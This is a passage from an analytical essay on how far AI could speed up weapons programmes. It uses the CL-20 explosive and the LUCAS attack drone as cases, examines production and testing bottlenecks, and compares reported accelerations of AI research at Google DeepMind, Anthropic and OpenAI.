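Durant gives several reasons in *The US is losing the race for better munitions*. After the Cold War, the military cared less about more powerful explosives and more about safety and cost. No weapon's requirements called for CL-20, and no budget paid for preparing it for use. Managers of existing weapons had little reason to accept the cost and risk of a change. Durant runs an organization that promotes new explosives, so he has an interest in the outcome. Hacker (2026), in *It is time to reconsider the costs of new energetics*,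 also favours wider use. He reports that the most common objection is the higher cost of testing, certifying and producing newer materials, which he considers fair. The military's reluctance may therefore have been partly reasonable.

AI could help most with making the case for a requirement. Hacker argues that officials should compare the price of a better explosive with the cost of a whole campaign, including the extra missiles and aircraft needed if weapons are weaker. AI could run many such comparisons and draft the study, but a senior officer would still have to accept the study's assumptions and put the result into a requirement.

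AI could help less with funding. Better predictions might reduce the number of tests, but somebody would have to pay for the rest and for a larger production line. AI would help least with finding a programme willing to adopt a new explosive, because it doesn't change the programme manager's incentives. A manager who adopts one risks a late weapon and higher costs, while much of the benefit goes to the forces that later need fewer missiles.

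Congress tried to change them in the defence law for fiscal 2024. It ordered pilot programmes to put CL-20 into three weapons, created an office to help new explosives into service and told the Pentagon to consider lethality when it compares options for new munitions. In July 2026 Hacker was still calling for the pilot programmes to expand.

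## Low-cost drones: designing weapons that are easier to build and test

The LUCAS drone (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) was in combat less than eight months after the Pentagon unveiled it, whereas the CL-20 explosive went decades without a buyer. LUCAS is a small propeller aircraft that carries explosives to a target and destroys itself on impact. The Pentagon got it quickly mainly by choosing something easy to build and test. This suggests the strongest reply to the sceptics, which is that the length of the later stages depends on the design, so engineers can choose a weapon that avoids the slowest stage.

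### Designing around the bottleneck

A drone carries no people, so it doesn't need the rocket-sled tests of ejection seats that the T-7A needed. If it flies only once, engineers don't have to show that its wings will last 30 years, and no unit has to stock spare parts for decades of upkeep. If it uses an engine that several companies already sell, production doesn't have to wait for a new engine line.

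Amdahl's law takes the length of each stage as given, which is reasonable only once engineers have settled on a design. Let T(d) be the time design d needs to reach a trained unit, P(d) its performance, and R the performance the military requires. Then

shortest programme = the minimum of T(d) over all designs with P(d) ≥ R

The military can shorten the programme by lowering the requirement, R, so that simpler designs qualify. Engineers can also examine more designs and perhaps find one that is quicker to build and test but still meets the requirement. AI should help with this search, but officers and officials must decide whether to lower the requirement.

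In the invented 12-year programme, making design ten times faster cut the total to 9.3 years. Suppose engineers instead do a third more design work and find a version that halves the time needed to test it and start production. Without AI, the programme takes 10.5 years, even though design takes a year longer. If AI also makes design ten times faster, the programme takes 6.9 years. AI may save more time if engineers use it to make a weapon easier to build and test than if they use it only to finish the drawings sooner. To do that, they need to predict what will be hard to make or test, which they can't do well without data from factories and test ranges.

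The same reasoning applies to scarce parts. Once a missile's design is settled, having more seekers does almost nothing to make up for a shortage of motors, but before then engineers can still choose a different motor.

### From unveiling to combat

SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, makes LUCAS. It showed the drone at the Pentagon on 16 July 2025, according to *LUCAS: Rapid Warfighting Acquisition in Action*, a newsletter essay that favours faster weapons buying. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) announced the first squadron in December. (CENTCOM is the US command for the Middle East.)

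| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | SpektreWorks shows LUCAS at the Pentagon |
| Summer 2025 | The company wins a $30 million contract |
| 3 December 2025 | CENTCOM announces a LUCAS squadron already in the Middle East |
| 16 December 2025 | A Navy ship launches a LUCAS for the first time |
| 28 February 2026 | US forces use LUCAS in combat, against Iran |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon's stock is "in the dozens" |

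Naval Aviation News (2026) describes the launch at sea, and *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reports the drone's first use in combat.

The seven and a half months from unveiling to combat do not include the earlier work. According to Army Technology, the prototypes displayed that July had gone from concept to development within 18 months. If that was true of LUCAS, its concept dates from no earlier than the start of 2024, and it went from concept to combat in at most a little over two years. GAO's average for major programmes is just over 12 years, though those weapons are far more complicated.

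SpektreWorks also started with a proven design. LUCAS is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers. Stone, Jeans and Roulette of Reuters report that defence analysts believe the Shahed is a copy of Israel's Harpy. SpektreWorks already made the FLM 136, a target drone that imitates the Shahed for air-defence training. Parsch (2025), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, thinks LUCAS is most likely an armed version of the FLM 136. The company therefore already had a flying airframe when it developed the weapon, and years of war had shown that the concept worked.

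AI does not appear to have played a part in the design. The newsletter essay and Steckler attribute it to reverse engineering, and Stone and colleagues report that CENTCOM described the drone as modelled on the Shahed. None of them mentions AI design tools. Software does matter in flight, since LUCAS can operate autonomously. According to DefenseScoop, the American defence company Shield AI says its Hivemind software will be the programme's "AI pilot". But the fast schedule is evidence that a simple design based on an existing drone can be developed quickly without AI.

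### What the Pentagon relaxed

Pentagon officials began with a "price point" in mind for the LUCAS drone and wanted several manufacturers to build it in large numbers, according to Colonel Nicholas Law, who directs experiments for the Pentagon's research office. The government owns the design, so it can hire other companies without the kind of ownership dispute that troubled the F-35 simulator. Stone and colleagues put the price at about $35,000, while DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut* gives $55,000 or less. For that price, the military accepted a small warhead. LUCAS typically carries about 18 kilograms of explosives, according to Aerospace America.

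The contract came through a programme that pays for production by companies new to the Pentagon. In July 2025 Hegseth also withdrew policies that had restricted drone production and buying, and reclassified small drones as expendable items. The reclassification covers only the two smallest of the Pentagon's size groups. The newsletter essay places the Shahed in the third group, so the change probably did not apply to LUCAS.

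Testing was far from finished when the first squadron deployed. On the day CENTCOM announced the squadron, Schauer (2025) reported in *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* that LUCAS was still flying with inert payloads. Its planned warhead had not been built, and safety certification was not complete. US forces used the drone in combat 87 days later. Officials have not said publicly whether they finished the certification in that time, waived part of it or used a different warhead. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from accepting more risk.

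A cheap weapon is also easier to test thoroughly. To be 95% confident that a weapon works at least 95% of the time, evaluators need 59 successful trials in a row. If each trial uses up a weapon, the test would take about $2.1 million worth of LUCAS drones at $35,000 each, or about $120 million worth of Tomahawk cruise missiles at over $2 million each. The military can also accept a less reliable drone, because it can send several to the same target.

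Ukraine has gone furthest in this direction. It cut its testing and approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. One soldier said of faulty drones, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone when others are available. But the American Switchblade, which costs roughly $100,000, performed poorly in Ukraine partly because its early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming. Soldiers discovered the fault in combat, after buyers had paid for the drones.

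Russia's Lancet attack drone shows how quickly a simple design can improve. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that the drone's makers gave up some sophistication to make it easier to manufacture, and that they respond to operators' complaints within weeks. Quick revisions matter more than a perfect first design if the enemy keeps changing its defences. Ruzic argues that this makes the Russian approach more lethal than the Western one, but the evidence is weaker for lethality than for speed. The 77.7% hit rate Ruzic cites is Russia's own claim, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often Lancets fail.

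### Eight barriers to autonomous drones

In August, Steckler listed eight barriers that slow the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as the example. Steckler did not sort them by whether AI could relieve them, so the last column below does, based on the paper's examples and evidence from other weapons.

| Barrier | Example | What AI could relieve |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power to recognise targets reliably | Much of it, through smaller and better models |
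| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout helicopter drone flew a year after its contract but needed six more years to be ready for operations | Analysis and choice of tests, but not most flights |
| Integration | Units have to train operators and keep drones, aircraft and artillery fire apart | Training and coordination, but not new doctrine |
| Industry | American makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Planning and some factory labour, but not missing suppliers |
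| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition | Paperwork, but not divided authority |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait up to an hour for permission to fire | Preparing the information, but not the commander's responsibility |
| Culture | The Army paired helicopters with an ageing drone for a decade, although units found it of little use | Little |
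| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Little |

Steckler expects a total war with a rival such as China to weaken most of the eight barriers, because leaders would agree on what they needed and stop defending old habits. Some technical and industrial problems would remain, as would the difficulty of integrating new weapons. War would therefore do most to weaken the cultural and political barriers, where AI can do little. AI could help with the technical and integration problems. Neither war nor AI can quickly supply a missing battery factory, so industry may be the hardest barrier to remove.

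AI built into drones could also ease the production bottleneck by reducing the number an army needs. According to a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300. If the share rises from 15% to 75%, an army needs 1.3 drones for each one that reaches its target, instead of 6.7. The same factory output then puts five times as many drones on target, a larger gain than a factory could expect from most planning software.

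The figures come mainly from small drones in Ukraine, whose pilots lose contact with them when the enemy jams their radio links. The gain would be smaller for a drone that already navigates well to a fixed target. Reaching a target also does not guarantee an accurate hit. Autonomy adds to testing, because evaluators have to check how the drone behaves around civilians and friendly troops. A developer who adds autonomy to save on production may spend longer proving the weapon is safe.

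### Robot factories

LUCAS shows that a drone with a simple design can still be far from mass production. At the published prices, the $30 million contract would have bought roughly 550 to 860 drones if it had paid for nothing else. But in March 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer told DefenseScoop that the stock was only "in the dozens" and that LUCAS was not yet in full-rate production. Some drones had already gone into combat, so total production was higher than that.

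Output has grown since then. The Pentagon had delivered over 1,300 one-way attack drones to the Middle East in 2026 by 4 November, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). That total covers every type and does not give LUCAS's share, but even if all were LUCAS drones, deliveries averaged only about 130 a month. Russia was firing roughly 180 Shaheds a day by late 2024, according to the newsletter essay, enough to use up 1,300 in about a week.

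Flexible, automated factories are meant to close such gaps. In conventional sheet-metal production, a press squeezes the metal between dies, heavy shaped tools that can take months to make. A robot can instead push a sheet into shape gradually by following a computer model, which engineers can edit to change the part. This makes it quicker to start production or correct a fault, though a press is usually faster for making thousands of identical parts once the dies exist.

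Machina, a Californian robotics company, has a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). It plans to send containerized factories close to the fighting. The company first has to develop and qualify a metal airframe made by its robots (Singsit, 2026, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones*), so in this case automation requires extra testing before it can increase output.

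The gap between promise and result is visible in several American drone projects:

| Project | What officials announced | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, begun in 2023 | Several thousand autonomous systems within 18–24 months | Hundreds of drones by August 2025 |
| LUCAS | Mass production by several manufacturers | Part of a total of more than 1,300 attack drones by November 2026 |
| Machina's container factory | Robots that can build LUCAS at remote sites | A contract in November 2026, with the airframe still to qualify |

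Replicator bought drones but still missed its target. Officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause, and Steckler also blames weak manufacturing capacity. The Pentagon has since set a larger goal, asking industry for more than 300,000 cheap drones under a separate programme, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

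Robots can form and drill airframes, and 3D printers can make brackets and housings. This could save considerable labour costs in the United States, where a skilled manufacturing worker earns over $5,000 a month, roughly ten times the Ukrainian wage. A container that makes ten airframes a day would remove the need to ship bulky airframes to the front, but it would still need ten engines, ten sets of electronics and ten warheads a day, all delivered on time. It would also need technicians to keep the robots working and someone trained to handle explosives to fit the warheads.

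Some of those parts come from very few suppliers. Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that only two or three companies in the world make certain electronic components for motors, and often none of them are American. The AI boom is also making it harder for the company to get engines, because builders of AI data centres buy the same models for their generators.

Drones need fast processors for AI, but they also need less advanced chips for flight control and radio links, and China is on course to dominate the market for these cheaper chips. One drone manufacturer quoted in Steckler's paper says components cost 100 times more without Chinese parts. That can't be true of every weapon, since LUCAS costs about as much as a Lancet, but it suggests that a ban on Chinese components could undo the savings from a simple design. Russia has a similar weakness, because the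 Lancet relies on smuggled Western components and production suffers when governments stop the shipments.

### Where a cheap drone can replace a missile

LUCAS is best suited to fixed targets that a small explosion can disable. The retired admiral Lorin Selby told Aerospace America that he would use it against a fuel depot or the radar protecting a hardened bunker, but not against the bunker itself. The drone's reported range of 500 miles lets its launch crew stay well behind the front.

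For those targets, the price difference means that most of the drones can fail and the attack can still succeed. One Tomahawk costs as much as 57 LUCAS drones at $35,000 each. If each drone has only a 5% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, at least one of the 57 has about a 95% chance of hitting. At $55,000 each, the same money buys 36 drones, and each would need about an 8% chance of getting through to give the same result. However, the chances are rarely independent, because a jammer that defeats one drone may defeat the whole group.

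A salvo of that size would also create shortages. It would use 57 engines and about a tonne of explosives, and it might have emptied the American stock in March. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch medium-sized and larger drones are also scarce, and they break after about 20 launches. Cheap drones ease a shortage of missiles only if the suppliers of engines, explosives and launchers can expand faster than the missile makers can.

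In the first strikes on Iran, US forces used LUCAS together with Tomahawks, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026). Using drones this way can make a stock of missiles last longer, even when drones can't replace the missiles entirely. If drones could destroy 60 of every 100 targets, missiles would be needed only for the other 40, so the same stock would cover two and a half times as many targets. It is unclear whether LUCAS had this effect in Iran. Commanders called it a success, but Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer who has written a book on drone warfare, told Aerospace America that it was too early to judge from public reports.

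Other missions leave designers much less choice. A submarine has to stay hidden underwater for months, so thousands of cheap drones would not make up for the boats that American yards are failing to build. An interceptor that stops ballistic missiles has to be fast and accurate enough to hit a target high in the air, and even a simpler design would have to be tested to prove that it can. The American THAAD interceptor system received its contract in 1992 and entered service in 2008, after years of failed tests. Lockheed Martin attributed the failures to rushed development and poor quality control. Cheap interceptors can replace expensive ones against slow drones such as the Shahed, which are much easier to hit.

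The Army now hopes to use long-range attack drones against harder targets, including warships (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*). A ship can move and shoot back while the drone is on its way, so the drone would need better sensors or a constant supply of targeting data. It would probably also need a larger warhead. Each addition would raise the price and bring back some of the testing that the Pentagon avoided by keeping LUCAS simple.

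## AI companies' own research: a case where most stages are digital

The LUCAS drone reached the field quickly because its designers avoided most of the slow physical stages. AI companies have even fewer such stages. Researchers code an idea for improving a model, test it on a small model and put what works into a large training run. After more tests, the company releases the new model over the internet. Nobody has to manufacture parts or book a test range, and the staff have the best AI tools available. If AI speeds up any kind of development from start to finish, it should be this one. A bottleneck that persists here should be even harder to remove from a weapons programme.

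### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. The laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, though the new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

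The 88% is a share of code changes and doesn't measure how long people spent on each one. Steering might mean a one-line instruction or a day of corrections, so the figure can't be used directly as a share of time in Amdahl's law.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

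Both accounts could be true. Four releases in five weeks may be variants of the same underlying work, so they are weak evidence of faster research. AI's help may also have grown between the report and the interview. Or AI may be keeping the index from slowing, because each improvement to a model tends to be harder to find than the last. A weapon with a fixed requirement is different, because time saved on the critical path leads directly to an earlier date. Google's finding is therefore weaker support for the sceptics than it first appears.

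### A doubling at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the AI company Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

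The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The finding concerns well-specified tasks, so it is narrower than the statement in AP's report (2026) that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

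METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times its old level. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

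The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in the post series *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast when the company introduced them in 2024, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, much of the doubling would be a one-time increase in speed rather than the start of a self-reinforcing process.

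On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, brought its forecasts forward in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that laboratory is Anthropic, as the timing suggests, the forecast and METR's assessment share much of their evidence and shouldn't count as independent findings.

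Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's further conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This counts against the sceptics more than the doubling does, because a team with eleven weeks of access to the data might have seen signs if some stage of AI research were about to become the limit.

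### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI provided a different kind of evidence in November, when it published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure the loss, researchers show the model text it has not seen before and record the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

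loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, where a lower loss means better predictions. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece of code rises by about 2% a year at the first rate and about 17% a year at the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

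The measure shows that pretraining improved sharply, but not why. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI then trained a model around March that combined two years of delayed research, and used its spare computing power for larger runs. At the fitted rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, while two years at the old rate would have lowered it by only 0.044. Catching up could therefore explain the whole change only if the old rate was unusually low, which is plausible if it includes the years when pretraining stalled. The test sample may also exaggerate the improvement, because a shift in training data towards code like OpenAI's own would lower the loss on this sample by more than it improved the model in general.

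Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second phase of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but two capability indexes show no matching break. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A sevenfold change in one phase of training is therefore compatible with a much smaller change in what the finished models can do.

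### Eight times the code

The gap between speeding up a task and speeding up a whole project is easiest to see in programming. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, while METR estimates that the company's work overall has sped up about twofold. The figures are compatible, since by Amdahl's law an eightfold speedup on 57% of the work would double the speed of the whole. But nobody has shown that the share is 57%, and useful work may have grown less than the amount of code.

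Two papers on chip design use the same law. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, start from a 2019 study of how 5,928 Microsoft software developers spent their time. Coding, fixing bugs, testing, reviewing code and writing documentation took about 44% of it. If AI made these tasks ten times faster, developers would finish their work 1.66 times as fast, and meetings would grow from 15% of their time to about a quarter. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, assumes that writing a chip design takes 20% of a project and becomes 20 times faster.

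| Example | Share of time | Speedup of that part | Speedup of the whole | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 44% | 10 | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| Software development, with code review no faster | 39% | 10 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| Chip design | 20% | 20 | 1.235 | 1.25 |

These figures are illustrative. The 44% comes from a survey, but the tenfold gain is an assumption, and both of Wang's inputs are invented. Lee and colleagues note that no comparable data on time use exist for chip designers. The second row is a variation on their example and may be closer to current practice. Hale (2026) writes in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that reviewing is becoming the next bottleneck as AI writes more code.

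Wang's paper also gives a more hopeful example, in which a change to a chip takes 100 units of time, with 20 for design, 10 for coordination and 70 for checking. Making the design work 20 times faster cuts the total to 81. If engineers can also show that three-quarters of the old checks are still valid, and tracking this takes four units, the total falls to 32.5, about three times as fast as before. The F-35 simulator had a similar problem, because each major software update required a new round of validation. Tools that could reliably identify which earlier results were unaffected by an update might save more time there than faster programming would. Wang warns that some changes affect almost everything, and then the record-keeping only adds work.

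AI is also less capable at some parts of research than at programming. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The test covers a single method, but it suggests that some of the thinking in AI research remains a bottleneck, even though the work is entirely digital.

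### What carries over to weapons

AI companies still face a physical bottleneck in computing power. Experiments have to wait for chips, and gw cites outside estimates that large training runs take three to four months. Gw also infers a gap of five to six months between two of OpenAI's recent large models. If the training run is on the critical path, making every other step instant would make that cycle only 1.25 to two times as fast. But better algorithms could shorten the run, and a company can move its chips from one experiment to another the same day. In the 15 months between two of the T-7A's sled tests, a developer at OpenAI's pace could have trained two or three generations of models.

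AI companies can also move people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, researchers whose tasks AI takes over switch to the tasks that remain. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power to run on, research output reaches at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the researchers could produce alone. With the paper's elasticity of substitution, σ = 0.61, the limit is about six times when AI does half the tasks and more than 360 times when it does nine-tenths. In simulations with fixed computing power and staff, progress accelerated without end in 49% of cases. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which could hold research back much sooner. Weapons programmes have less freedom to switch. An aircraft designer with free time can help to plan a test, but can't become a second test range, a qualified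 supplier of gloveboxes or a vote in Congress.

The need to check AI's work applies more directly to weapons development. Google DeepMind describes validation as a new bottleneck in science and notes that breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science can rest on reasoning alone. Reasoning alone is seldom enough to validate a weapon. A programmer can rerun a test within minutes, whereas the T-7A's engineers had to prepare another cockpit, sled and set of dummies.

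Weapons designers will probably also benefit less from the same tools. AI models learned programming from billions of lines of public code, but most chip designs are trade secrets. Lee and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to training AI for chip work. Much weapons data is classified, and some, such as data on how a blast in a closed cockpit affects a pilot's brain, has hardly been collected.

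Suppose the doubling that METR estimates for Anthropic did carry over to design and contracting, which consist mostly of office work. The hypothetical 12-year programme would then take 9.5 years. Cutting it to six years would require prototype building, testing and the start of production to become twice as fast too, and AI research offers little evidence about those stages.
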